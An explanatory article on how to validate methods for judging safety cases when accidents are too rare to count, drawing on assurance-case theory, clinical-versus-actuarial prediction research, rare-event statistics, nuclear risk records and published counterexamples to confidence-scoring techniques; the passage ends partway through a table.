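# How to validate methods for judging safety arguments when accidents are too rare to count

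## Safety arguments, ways of judging them, and what a criterion is

A safety case is a documented argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers also call it an assurance case, a broader term that covers similar arguments about security or reliability. Companies write safety cases for offshore platforms, railways, military equipment and some medical devices. Someone else, often a regulator or customer, reads the case and decides whether the system may go into service.

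That decision rests on a judgement of how strong an argument is. Some people rely on an experienced reviewer's overall impression, some work through a fixed sequence of checks, and some calculate a score. The direct way to find out which method works best would be to compare the verdicts with which systems later hurt people. Systems that have passed such a review fail catastrophically too rarely for that, so researchers have looked for substitutes. Their work draws on safety engineering and on the psychology of testing, a field that has studied how to check judgements against outcomes for a century.

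### What a safety case contains

The practice grew out of British dissatisfaction with rules that prescribed particular precautions. In the 1970s the United Kingdom's Committee on Safety and Health at Work found that such rules encouraged people to comply without thinking, and that many were out of date by the time they took effect or soon after. According to *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016), the UK then required operators to assess their own risks, choose controls, and commission independent audits. The approach later spread to offshore oil and gas and to the railways.

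Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2012) outline a simple safety case in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence*. Its main claim is that the system is safe. Two subclaims support it, one that the designers have eliminated hazard A and the other that they have eliminated hazard B, and three pieces of evidence support the subclaims. Suppose the system is a hospital pump that feeds a drug into a vein. Hazard A is an overdose, and the evidence against it is a test report on the software's dose limit and a fault tree analysis, which traces an unwanted event back to the failures that could cause it. Hazard B is air in the line, and the evidence against it is a bench test of the air detector.

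The safety argument is the reasoning that joins these pieces. Its most important step in the skeleton is the unstated inference that the system is safe if hazards A and B are gone. A reader can accept every piece of evidence and still reject that inference, because a flat battery might also kill the patient.

Goodenough and colleagues call a reason to doubt some part of an argument a defeater, and they sort defeaters by the part they challenge. A rebutting defeater contradicts the claim itself, as a recorded overdose would. An undercutting defeater, such as the flat battery, gives a reason to think the conclusion may not follow even if all the premises are true. An undermining defeater casts doubt on a premise, as would the discovery that the bench test used a different model of detector. Nobody can list every defeater in advance, any more than a hazard analysis can list every hazard, so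 a safety argument is never a proof and its strength is a matter of degree.

Real cases are far larger than the pump's. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), a paper on automating the review of assurance cases, cites an air traffic control case that may exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. It also describes the usual process, in which the developer prepares the case and reviews it internally, and the certification authority then accepts or rejects it. The authority accepts a case when it finds no major flaw in the reasoning or weakness in the evidence.

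That test of acceptance concerns the document, not whether the system will be safe, and "confidence" can refer to either. Goodenough and colleagues ask whether a degree of confidence measures how likely the claim is to be true or how well justified someone is in believing it, and they wrote in 2012 that no adequate answer existed. The choice affects how one would test a judging method. If confidence means likelihood of truth, the system's later history bears on it directly, but if it means justification, an accident can follow a well-argued case without anyone having judged the case wrongly.

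### Three families of judging method

A judging method is a procedure that turns a safety argument into a verdict or score for its strength. The simplest is the overall expert verdict, in which a reviewer reads the case, questions the developers and decides whether the argument is good enough. Practitioners sometimes mark the pieces of evidence in a diagram of the argument with traffic-light colours, which records the reviewer's impressions but not how to combine them into an overall judgment.

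Such a reviewer can take account of anything, including things a form would leave out. But Yu and colleagues describe reviewers who must find the argument in hundreds of pages, who know the system less well than its developers do, and who may end up commenting on presentation without examining the argument's structure. Rushby (2015), in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*, worries most about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour whatever supports what one already believes.

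A staged or checklist review breaks the reading into parts. The best-known version comes from Tim Kelly, who invented the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a way of drawing a safety argument as a tree of labelled shapes. The GSN standard now uses his four stages:

1. Argument comprehension: the reviewer identifies the claims, the evidence and the steps between them.
2. Well-formedness checks: the reviewer looks for errors of structure, such as a claim with nothing beneath it.
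3. Expressive sufficiency checks: the reviewer decides whether the author has written down enough for anyone to assess the argument.
4. Argument criticism and defeat: the reviewer looks for defeaters and decides whether the argument survives them.

The pump's case could pass the first three stages without anyone noticing the flat battery. Only the fourth stage requires the reviewer to think about the pump as well as the diagram, and it relies on expert judgement, though the expert is better prepared by then. Standards that list objectives work in a related way. DO-178C, the guidelines for software on commercial aircraft, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software. Rushby reports that its defenders usually cite the historical record. As of 2015, investigators had traced no serious airliner incident to faulty software, although they had traced some to faulty requirements. He questions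 how far that record applies to new kinds of system and new methods of assurance.

The remaining family of methods calculates a score for how confident one should be in the top claim. An analyst rates the pieces at the bottom of the argument, chooses rules or weights for combining the ratings, and works upward. Graydon and Holloway describe one such technique, by Denney, Pai and Habli. The analyst rates each source of uncertainty on a five-point scale from very low to very high, and each higher node's value is a weighted average of the nodes below that feed it. For the pump, an analyst who gives the overdose claim 0.9 and the air claim 0.6, and weights overdose twice as heavily, gets (2 × 0.9 + 0.6) / 3 = 0.8. Goodenough and colleagues prefer to count defeaters, which are reasons for doubt. If reviewers have listed ten and resolved seven, the measure of confidence is seven out of ten. The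 same argument can therefore receive different scores, and one can't tell from the arithmetic which is the better guide.

Proponents of calculated scores have mostly supported them with a worked example whose answer looks plausible. Graydon and Holloway object that one plausible example cannot show that a technique gives the right answer in most similar cases, let alone that it does better on average than the alternatives. They argue that showing this requires controlled experiments or a study of the historical record.

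### Clinical and actuarial prediction

Psychologists have made a similar comparison, between expert judgement and formulas, for more than seventy years. Paul Meehl's book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) asked how best to combine the facts about a person into a forecast. In the clinical method, an expert weighs the facts mentally. In the statistical method, the forecaster applies a fixed formula derived from recorded cases and their outcomes. Meehl had about 20 studies comparing the two, and the statistical method equalled or beat the clinicians in every one, according to *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996). Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed a much larger body of studies in *Science* in 1989 and came to the same conclusion.

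The most commonly cited figures come from *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling, of 136 studies of human health and behaviour. Mechanical prediction was on average about 10% more accurate than clinical prediction. It did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis, while clinical prediction did substantially better in 6% to 16%. In a later preface, transcribed in Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, Meehl put the clinicians' share at no more than 5%. The average advantage of mechanical prediction was therefore modest, and in many studies neither method had a clear lead. When the two perform about equally, the formula is still the more practical choice because it costs little to apply and gives the same answer every time.

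All of these studies needed people whose later history was on file. A researcher gives the clinician and the formula the same facts about each person, as they stood beforehand, and scores both sets of forecasts against what happened, such as whether the patient relapsed, the student graduated or the prisoner reoffended. *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction* (Dawes, Faust and Meehl, 1993) opens with parole in Pennsylvania, where offenders with maximum terms of two years or longer are considered for parole after serving half of the maximum. Parole suits this kind of research because there are many decisions and their outcomes are known fairly soon. Without recorded outcomes, the researcher could still measure how often the clinician and the formula disagree, but could not tell which is right.

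These results do not directly support calculated confidence scores for safety cases. An actuarial rule takes its weights from recorded outcomes, whereas the 0.9, the 0.6 and the double weight in the pump's score all came from an analyst's opinion. A defender of the scores could fairly reply that Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed in 1974 that linear formulas do well even with improvised or random weights. But they could show this only because they had outcomes to score the formulas against and already knew whether each predictor rose or fell with the outcome. Nobody has comparable knowledge about the ratings in a safety score.

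### The criterion problem

Psychologists check a test or judgement against a measured outcome, which they call the criterion. Validity is how closely a verdict matches what it is meant to assess, which for a safety argument is the real safety of the system. Reliability is how far repeated or independent assessments of the same thing agree. A method can be reliable without being valid. For example, two reviewers who both overlook battery faults can agree that a pump is safe and both be wrong.

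For a test that yields a number, the usual index of validity is the correlation between test scores and criterion scores across a group of people, a figure between −1 and 1. Unreliability in either measure pulls this figure towards zero. Charles Spearman's classic formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the criterion)

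If the true correlation is 0.60, the test's reliability 0.81 and the criterion's reliability 0.49, the researcher will observe a correlation of 0.60 × √(0.81 × 0.49), or about 0.38, so a good test will look mediocre because the criterion is unreliable. Employment psychologists already understood this practical problem in the 1920s. The 1926 manual *Procedures in employment psychology* gives the criterion's reliability the same weight as the test's in its chapter on *Criteria of Vocational Success*, and mentions an investigation that its organisers had to abandon "for lack of a sound criterion".

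The manual uses a study by a psychologist named Snow, who wanted tests for taxicab drivers that would reduce accidents, to show how carefully a criterion must be chosen. Each driver's accident count, which seems the natural measure, depends on where and when he works as well as how carefully he drives. A man who works nights in a crowded district will have more accidents than an equally careful man on quiet suburban streets.

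In wartime, the United States Army Air Forces wanted tests for selecting aircrew that would maximise the effectiveness of both training and combat. Thorndike (1947), in *Problems and Techniques*, describes how his colleagues validated a new test. They gave it to a large group of cadets, put the scores aside until most of the cadets had finished training, and then compared the scores with the training results. The criterion was therefore usually success in training, although the tests were also meant to improve success in combat. Thorndike judged criteria by their relevance, reliability and freedom from bias.

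His textbook *Personnel Selection* (1949) distinguished ultimate, intermediate and immediate criteria. The ultimate criterion is the complete final goal, which for a pilot might be effective service over a whole career. It can seldom be measured. An immediate criterion is one that is available soon, such as a flying-school grade, and an intermediate criterion falls between the two, such as a commander's rating after some months in a squadron. Bechtoldt (1951) pointed out that when selection happens in stages, the criterion at one stage can serve as a predictor of the next. On this view, a flying-school grade is a forecast of combat performance, and that forecast has to be checked, as does any other substitute for the ultimate criterion.

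A substitute can go wrong in two ways, which the textbook chapter *Evaluating Criterion* calls deficiency and contamination. A criterion is deficient when it leaves out part of what matters, as flying-school grades leave out composure under fire. Deficiency is hard for researchers to estimate because it includes parts of the goal they never thought of. A criterion is contaminated when it picks up something that is not part of the goal, as a grade does when it reflects an instructor's leniency, or an accident count when it reflects the district a driver works in.

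Contamination is especially dangerous when the people who judge the outcome already know the prediction. Grove and Meehl discuss an early comparison, from 1941, in which hospital staff predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to shock therapy, and a staff meeting later rated how they had responded. The predictions probably influenced the ratings, which would have made the staff look more accurate than they were. The 1926 manual had already prescribed the remedy, which is to keep the test results from the raters.

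Personnel psychologists have never settled how to measure success. *The Criterion Problem* (Austin and Villanova, 1992) surveys 75 years of the subject, and the National Academies' *Performance Assessment for the Workplace, Volume II* (1991) records continuing disagreement over whether to combine several measures into one or keep them separate. The choice matters in practice because a predictor may improve results in one part of an organisation and harm them in another, according to *Criterion Theory and Development* (2018), teaching notes from the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP). Methods for judging safety cases could behave the same way. A staged review might be good at catching missing evidence but poor at noticing a hazard that nobody listed, and a single average would hide the difference.

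Some psychologists gave up looking for one perfect criterion and turned to construct validity. They check whether a test relates to many other measures as theory predicts, so validation doesn't depend on a single imperfect outcome. This is a reasonable approach, but it requires a theory good enough to predict those relations and several independent measures to check them.

The ultimate criterion for a safety argument is whether the system, over its whole life and in the setting the safety case describes, causes more harm than the case allows. That answer comes too rarely and too late, so methods have to be validated against something else. The candidates are logical tests that need no outcome, lesser incidents and leftover faults, reviews of safety cases that preceded accidents, experiments with seeded flaws (defects that the experimenters insert so that they know the right answer), agreement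 between assessors, and the consensus of experts.

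## Why accident records cannot supply the criterion

Accident records fail as a criterion mainly because they are too short. The lower the accident rate a safety case claims, the longer the record needed to check it, and checking the rates regulators ask for takes thousands or even millions of years of operation. Reviews also change which systems go into service and in what condition, so even a long enough record would be hard to interpret.

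### How long a clean record has to be

Suppose accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per system-year, a system-year being one system operating for one year. The probability of no accident in n system-years is then e^(−λn). If there has been none, a high rate becomes hard to believe, and by convention statisticians exclude any rate that would produce so clean a record less than 5% of the time. The borderline rate is the one for which

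e^(−λn) = 0.05, so that λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if no accidents occur in n system-years, the 95% upper bound on the accident rate is about 3/n. Supporting a claim of at most one accident in 10,000 system-years therefore takes about 30,000 system-years without an accident. A hundred identical systems would need 300 years to accumulate that much operation, and a single accident in that time would raise the requirement to about 47,000 system-years.

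A system that meets its claimed accident rate can still fail a test that requires 30,000 system-years without an accident. If its claimed and true rates are both 1 in 10,000 per system-year, it has only a 5% chance of passing. A system ten times safer still has about a 26% chance of failing. To have a good chance of demonstrating a claimed rate, a manufacturer therefore has to build a system much safer than the claim requires.

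Aviation requires far lower rates. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) quote the usual requirement for civil airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They add that, at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have only about a 0.1 probability of even one such failure in 30 years. A regulator who monitored the fleet for all 30 years would probably see no such failure, whether the aircraft met the requirement or had twice the permitted failure rate.

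In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long it would take to test a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Its mean time to failure is about ten billion hours, so a single unit would run for an average of 1.1 million years before it failed. Testing 10,000 units at once would produce one failure in an average of 114 years, and one failure is too few to estimate a rate. To distinguish this system from one that fails ten times as often, with a small risk of error in either direction, testers would need three failures, which would take an average of 342 years with 10,000 units.

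Butler and Finelli also examined two ways of shortening the wait. One is a reliability growth model, which extrapolates from the way a program's failure rate falls as testers find and fix faults. They fitted such a model to published data on six programs. For one of them, it predicted that testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required rate, and that finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

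The other is redundancy, in which separate teams write three versions of a program and the system acts on the majority's answer. If the versions fail independently, each can have a modest failure rate and the system will still have a tiny one. But when John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. To show that joint failures are rare enough, engineers would have to observe the system for as long as they would a system without redundancy. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 100,000 hours and fail together once in ten million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who then assumed independence would underestimate the system's failure rate several hundredfold.

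Their conclusion also applies to methods for judging safety arguments. Experiments can show that a reliability model is wrong, but can never show that it is right for extremely reliable software, because only much less reliable systems fail often enough to study. The model that predicts best for those systems may not predict best for extremely reliable ones. A reviewing method that works well on ordinary software could do badly on flight controls, and accident counts would not reveal this.

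Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result by Bayesian reasoning, which starts from a prior belief and revises it as evidence arrives. For an observer who starts with almost no opinion, the chance that a system with t₀ failure-free hours behind it will survive another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000, but only about one chance in a thousand of another million. An observer who is confident of a million hours after testing for a thousand must have been nearly that confident before the test.

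The same paper considers how far to trust a development method with a perfect record. If all n of its products have met their targets, and the observer began with no opinion, the expected probability that the next will do so is (n + 1)/(n + 2). The formula also applies to a method of approval. Ten approvals that all turned out to be justified would give 11/12, leaving a one-in-twelve chance that the next approval is a mistake. Knowing that all ten were justified would require confirming that each system met its target, which raises the problem of the long record again.

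Littlewood and Strigini (2011) acknowledged in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that computing had eased some of these limits, because cheap, fast machines can simulate far longer tests than were possible in 1990. Doubt then shifts to whether the simulator and the program that checks its answers are correct. Reliability requirements had also risen. The protection system of Britain's Sizewell B reactor needed a failure probability of no more than one in ten million each time it was called upon, and the one proposed for the newer EPR design needed no more than one in a billion.

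### Comparing strong verdicts with weak ones

Showing that systems judged strong have fewer accidents than systems judged weak would be enough to validate a judging method, even without proof that any particular system is safe. Suppose a method sorts systems into a "strong" group, with a true accident rate of 1 per 10,000 system-years, and a "weak" group, with a true rate of 1 per 1,000. Both groups operate for the same number of system-years. This is a very good method, since the two groups' accident rates differ tenfold.

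If the method were worthless, each accident would be as likely to come from one group as from the other, like the toss of a coin. If it works as described, ten accidents out of every eleven will come from the weak group. A researcher could wait for eight accidents and declare the method useful if at least seven came from the weak group. A worthless method would pass that test 9 times in 256, or 3.5% of the time, which is within the usual 5% limit. The good method would pass it with probability

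(10/11)⁸ + 8 × (1/11) × (10/11)⁷ ≈ 0.84

A test's power is its chance of detecting a real difference. With fewer than eight accidents, no test of this kind reaches 65% power.

The accident rate averaged over the two groups is 0.00055 per system-year, so it would take about 14,500 system-years (8 / 0.00055) to observe eight accidents. With 100 systems in service, that is 145 years. If both rates fall by the same factor, the number of accidents needed stays the same, but the time needed to observe them grows by that factor.

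| Accident rate, strong group | Accident rate, weak group | System-years for 8 accidents | Years with 100 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 14,500 | 145 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 145,000 | 1,450 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 1,450,000 | 14,500 |

A method that separates strong arguments from weak ones less sharply takes longer to validate. If the weak group has only twice the accident rate of the strong one, the researcher needs about 60 accidents. If the strong group has 1 accident per 10,000 system-years, those 60 would take some 400,000 system-years to accumulate.

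The record lengths in the table are only enough to show whether one method is better than chance. Regulators and engineers would rather know whether a staged review is better than an expert's overall verdict, or whether a calculated score is better than either. Comparing methods takes a longer record, because two sensible methods will agree about most systems and only the systems on which they disagree can help to decide between them.

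### Rejected systems, repaired arguments and luck

The example assumed that weak systems operate for as long as strong ones, but a regulator who trusts the verdicts will keep most weak systems out of service. If weak systems account for only a tenth of the operating years, eight accidents are still enough for the test, but collecting them takes about 42,000 system-years. If the regulator blocks every weak system, the two groups cannot be compared, because the record shows how often approved systems had accidents but not how often the rejected ones would have had them. It would therefore not show that an over-strict assessor had rejected many safe systems.

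Parole studies also lack outcomes for the cases that were refused, since a prisoner who is kept in prison cannot reoffend outside. The Army Air Forces psychologists avoided this problem by not using the cadets' scores to select them. A regulator could not do the same, because that would mean letting a reactor with a weak safety argument run for forty years as an experiment.

Accident records can also mislead because developers usually repair the weaknesses that reviewers find. Suppose a reviewer calls the hospital pump's safety argument weak because it does not consider a flat battery. The manufacturer adds a backup battery and an alarm, and the pump then runs for years without harming anyone. A researcher who compared the original verdict with the later record would count the reviewer as wrong, although the review may be the reason the pump is safe. The researcher could use the verdict on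 the revised argument instead, but almost every argument that reaches service has been judged acceptable by then, which leaves too few differing verdicts to compare with the record. The developer may also have added a missing explanation to the document without changing the pump. A researcher would therefore need to know what changed after each review as well as what the reviewer said.

Accident records also depend on things other than the safety argument, such as crews, maintenance, management and the setting, just as the accident counts of taxi drivers in the 1920s depended on the district. Luck affects them even more. Over a 30-year life, a system with an accident rate of 1 in 1,000 a year has about a 97% chance of never having an accident, and one with a rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 99.7% chance. One accident-free lifetime is therefore almost no evidence of which kind of system it was. An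 accident is better evidence, since it is about ten times as likely with the weaker system, but the stronger system can still have one.

Researchers on software standards discussed several of these problems at a workshop in Newcastle upon Tyne on 13 May 2014, which considered whether standards such as DO-178C, the airliner software guidelines, work. Developers build software to a standard and find out later whether the system is safe. *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, the account by the workshop's organisers, Graydon and Holloway, describes this as an experiment for which nobody has planned the data collection. Participants did not agree on what "work" means. A standard might reduce uncertainty about whether software is safe, prevent particular known mistakes, or make developers more competent. It might also work simply by giving certifiers the power to demand a safer design. In that case,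 its success would consist largely of the repairs that make the accident record hard to interpret.

Graydon and Holloway also give reasons why the good safety record that defenders of such standards cite isn't enough to show that the standards work. Developers' care may explain both why their software is safe and why they follow standards well. Some assessors are more lenient than others, and standards change over the years. Companies are also reluctant to release their records, for fear of lawsuits or of helping competitors.

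In *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, McDermid (2014) accepts that nobody can demonstrate a correlation between standards and accidents, and proposes uncertainty as the measure instead. Researchers would write out the argument implicit in a standard, list the remaining sources of doubt, and check whether the standard's stricter levels remove more doubt than its laxer ones. Experts could do this on paper first, followed by student experiments and company data. The test is practical, and it is informative because a standard could fail it. Passing would show that the standard reduces the doubts the researchers listed, but an accident could still arise from a source of doubt they had not listed.

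### Pooled records: nuclear reactors

One way to lengthen the record is to pool many systems. Nuclear power is the best-known case, because its regulators work with explicit predictions and the world's reactors have a long enough combined operating history to include serious accidents. The predictions come from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts identify the combinations of equipment failures and human errors that could damage a reactor's core. They estimate the probability of each failure or error from component data, then combine these estimates into a core damage frequency, the expected number of core-damage accidents per reactor-year.

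According to Downer and Ramana (2020), in *Empires built on sand*, the French manufacturer Areva told a British regulator to expect about one core damage incident per 1.6 million reactor-years from its EPR design. Power reactors have actually suffered core damage roughly once every 1,900 to 3,700 reactor-years, depending on which accidents one includes. Even Fukushima can be counted as one accident or three. Downer and Ramana say that the observed rate is orders of magnitude higher than the promised one, however one counts.

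The pooled record of about 15,000 reactor-years is long enough to make a core damage frequency of 1 in 100,000 per reactor-year implausible as an average for all the reactors that have operated. If every reactor had that frequency, one would expect 0.15 accidents over that period. There have been three, counting only Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, and counting Fukushima as one accident. The chance of three or more at that rate would be about 1 in 2,000.

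Downer and Ramana argue that regulators and the public trust reactor assessments for a poor reason, which is that they come from the same profession as other engineering claims and look similar. Those other claims generally deserve trust because experience keeps confirming them: bridges stay up and cars start. Experience cannot confirm reactor assessments in the same way, because reactors are so few and their designs so varied that collecting enough data would take thousands of years. When accidents have happened, governments have treated them as unrepresentative of the industry, and dismissing accidents this way would protect almost any prediction from the evidence.

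The United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had already responded to a similar charge. After Fukushima, critics complained that simple statistics gave much higher accident rates than risk assessments did, and that no assessment had predicted the accident that occurred there. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016) reports that George Apostolakis, then an NRC commissioner, thought the statistical comparison was oversimplified and that critics making the second complaint misunderstood what the models are for. The paper also stresses that the agency never bases a decision on risk assessment alone.

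The charge of oversimplification has some merit. A worldwide average mixes old plants with new ones, and Soviet reactors with American ones, while an assessment concerns a particular design at a particular site. Littlewood and Strigini had pointed out in 1993 that past systems are evidence about a new one only if the new one belongs to the same population. None of the accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl or Fukushima involved an EPR, so the pooled record does not refute Areva's figure.

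But if older reactors are too different from the EPR for their accidents to count against it, their safe operation cannot count in its favour. By the rule of three, direct support for a rate of one accident in 1.6 million reactor-years would require about 4.8 million reactor-years without an accident. Until then, the figure depends on the model and its assumptions. Downer and Ramana criticise the confidence that people place in such figures, and their criticism stands because the reply gives no independent reason for that confidence.

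Pooled reactor data are also a weak basis for comparing methods of judging safety arguments, because they combine plants that different regulators approved on different grounds and do not sort those plants by the strength of their arguments. Even a reliable worldwide accident rate would not show whether any particular method had helped.

### Assurance as evidence of no faults

Engineers may be able to avoid part of this difficulty by changing what the assurance work is supposed to show. The many checks that DO-178C requires are meant to find mistakes in requirements, designs and code, not to measure a failure rate. Littlewood and Strigini concluded in 2011 that such work is better understood as evidence that the software contains no relevant faults. They called the probability that it contains none the "probability of perfection".

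Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, turned this idea into a theory of certification and presented it for the Newcastle workshop. Let p_nf be the probability that the software is free of faults that could cause a failure of the severity in question ("nf" for "nonfaulty"), and let p_F|f be the probability that it fails on any one demand if it does have such a fault. For an airliner, a demand might be one flight. Software without faults always survives. Software with a fault survives n independent demands with probability (1 − p_F|f)ⁿ. The probability of surviving n demands is therefore

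p_srv(n) = p_nf + (1 − p_nf) × (1 − p_F|f)ⁿ

The term p_nf on the right does not depend on n. If assurance justifies a 99% probability that the software has no relevant fault, then the chance of no such failure over the whole life of the aircraft type is at least 99%, however many flights that involves. An ordinary bound on the failure rate cannot support this conclusion, because the chance of survival it implies keeps falling as n grows.

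Certifiers also want some protection in case the software does have a fault. If it has already survived r demands in testing or service, predicting how it will handle later ones would normally require knowing how likely faults of different sizes are, and nobody does. The proposal uses a result by Strigini and Povyakalo, who showed that the worst case puts all the doubt on a fault of one particular size. For a given p_nf, a prediction based on that case cannot be too optimistic. Rushby and colleagues find that for values of p_nf above 0.9, the prediction rises well above p_nf once r exceeds about a tenth of n. When p_nf is 0.9 and r is exactly a tenth of n, the worst-case chance of surviving all n demands is about 0.93.

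An airliner type may make 100 million flights or more, but it may make only a thousand test flights before certification. Rushby and colleagues argue that the certifier does not need to predict safety over the type's whole life at once. At first only a few aircraft will fly for, say, six months, and a thousand test flights may be enough to support a prediction for that period. The flights made in those six months then help predict the next six, when the fleet will be larger. If each period can extend the total tenfold, five periods take it from a thousand flights to 100 million.

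The experiments they suggest would begin by estimating p_nf. One way is to ask certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of DO-178C objectives would ever fail because of the kind of mistake those objectives are meant to catch. Another is to count how many such systems have been in use without ever showing that kind of failure. The authors admit that both methods are weak. They would then ask certifiers whether they accept the populated model as an account of their own reasoning. That would test whether experts find the theory believable, not whether it is true.

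The prediction can be tested in a limited way. An early failure in software that certifiers had rated at 0.99 would be strong evidence that the rating was too high, and several such failures across different systems would discredit the ratings as a group. The theory requires some proportion of assessed systems to have no relevant fault, and evaluators can check that proportion by counting systems instead of accidents. This provides more evidence than accident counts can for a single system.

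Counting to the necessary precision is still slow. To support a claim that no more than 1% of assessed systems contain a relevant fault, the rule of three requires about 300 systems, all free of such faults. Each would also have to run long enough for any fault to appear. Littlewood and Strigini mention data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A program whose only fault was of that kind would have the same service record as a program with no faults.

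A failure could show that the software has a fault, but a clean record still could not prove that it has none, so p_nf would continue to depend on judgement about the quality of the assurance. The formula also assumes that demands are independent and that conditions stay the same, but a new airport or a modified sensor could expose a fault that earlier flights never reached. Software that meets its specification can also be dangerous if the specification is wrong. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that direct measurement is possible in at least one worthwhile case but unlikely to be practical in every case.

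## Tests that need no outcomes: coherence checks and counterexamples

Researchers don't need accident data to show that a judging method is wrong. They can write an argument whose correct verdict is obvious and apply the method to it. Suppose the hospital pump's safety argument includes a test report showing that the software's dose limit does not work. A method that gives this argument a high score has a fault, whether or not a pump has ever harmed a patient. Researchers can also compare arguments in pairs. Two versions that describe the same system and evidence should get about the same score, and a change that obviously matters to safety should affect the score.

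Calculated scores are easy to test in this way, because anyone can put new numbers into a published formula. An expert's overall verdict has no formula, so researchers have to give reviewers flawed arguments to judge, which takes much more work.

### Twelve ways to calculate confidence

Graydon and Holloway, of NASA's Langley Research Center, tried to refute every technique they could find for calculating confidence, twelve in all, from fifteen papers. Most of the papers present the confidence score as a way to help decide whether to put a system into service.

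Five of the techniques use Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of uncertain statements in which arrows show which statements depend on which. The analyst supplies probabilities for the statements at the bottom and a rule for each one above, and software works out the rest. Denney, Pai and Habli's weighted averages are one such rule. Hobbs and Lloyd suggest another, the "noisy-or", for a claim that any of several items of evidence could establish. If item i would establish it with probability pᵢ, the probability of the claim is

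1 − (1 − k) × (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × …

where the product runs over the items that hold, and k is the chance that the claim is true even if none of them does.

Six techniques use Dempster–Shafer theory or one of its relatives, which let an analyst hold back some belief as "don't know". Ayoub and colleagues split each rating into three shares that add up to one: S for how far the evidence is sufficient, I for how far it is insufficient, and U for uncertainty. When two independent pieces of evidence support the same claim, the combined sufficiency is

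S = (S₁S₂ + S₁U₂ + U₁S₂) / (1 − S₁I₂ − I₁S₂)

In Ayoub and colleagues' example, a fault tree analysis with shares of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2 and a test with shares of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.3 combine to give a sufficiency of 0.815, more than either gives alone. For claims that cover different hazards, Ayoub and colleagues take a weighted average of the shares instead. Duan and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues use other combination rules, and Cyra and Górski multiply beliefs together for some kinds of step. Yamamoto's technique, the twelfth, is a plain weighted average of ratings from −2 (strongly unsatisfied) to 2 (strongly satisfied).

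Only two of the twelve techniques had any empirical support: an experiment with students for Cyra and Górski's, and a survey of experts for one by Nair and colleagues. Several papers appealed to the underlying mathematics. Nair and colleagues, for example, listed coherence properties that their theory guarantees: if every premise rates "high", so does the conclusion, and if no premise rates "high", the conclusion doesn't either. Graydon and Holloway point out that two much simpler rules, taking the weaker of two ratings or averaging them, have the same properties but give different scores. At most one of the three rules can be right, and checking for these properties can't identify which.

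Before looking for faults, Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each published example, so that nobody could blame a bad result on misuse of the method. Cyra and Górski had not published the functions that turn phrases such as "with high confidence" into numbers, but they lent their software. Duan and colleagues had used an older version of a formula and agreed that one published figure was wrong. Nair and colleagues declined to share their tool, so Graydon and Holloway rebuilt the calculation in a spreadsheet. They noticed that the published rule for turning the calculation's result into a word would always give "medium".

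Graydon and Holloway found counterexamples to nine of the twelve papers, usually by changing the original example as little as possible and keeping its weights and rules. Two of the others had no reproducible worked example, and the statements in the third, by Hobbs and Lloyd, were too unclear to allow a fair variant.

### One missing piece among many

The commonest fault comes from averaging. Suppose a system has 21 hazards of equal weight, and an analyst has full confidence that engineers have controlled 20 of them and none at all that they have controlled the last. The average is

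(20 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 21 ≈ 0.95

A regulator who accepts anything above 0.9 would approve the system even though one hazard is uncontrolled. The gap lowers the score less in a longer argument, and with 101 hazards the score would be 0.99.

Graydon and Holloway built such cases from the published examples. In their variant of Ayoub and colleagues' argument, 21 hazards each have good evidence until someone discovers that the engineers gave the theorem prover the wrong premises for one hazard, making that proof worthless. The table shows how little this and similar discoveries changed the scores.

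| Technique | Flaw | Score without the flaw | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayoub and colleagues | Worthless proof for 1 of 21 hazards | 0.801 | 0.765 |
| Denney, Pai and Habli | Airspeed sensor fails more often than the limit allows | "High" most likely (64%) | "Medium" most likely (60%) |
| Duan and colleagues | Software fails a test | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Yamamoto | Engineer doubts that 1 of 10 hazards is under control | 2.00 | 1.85 |
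| Zeng and colleagues | Very low confidence in 1 of 4 safety requirements | 98.8% in "very high" | 97.3% in "very high" |

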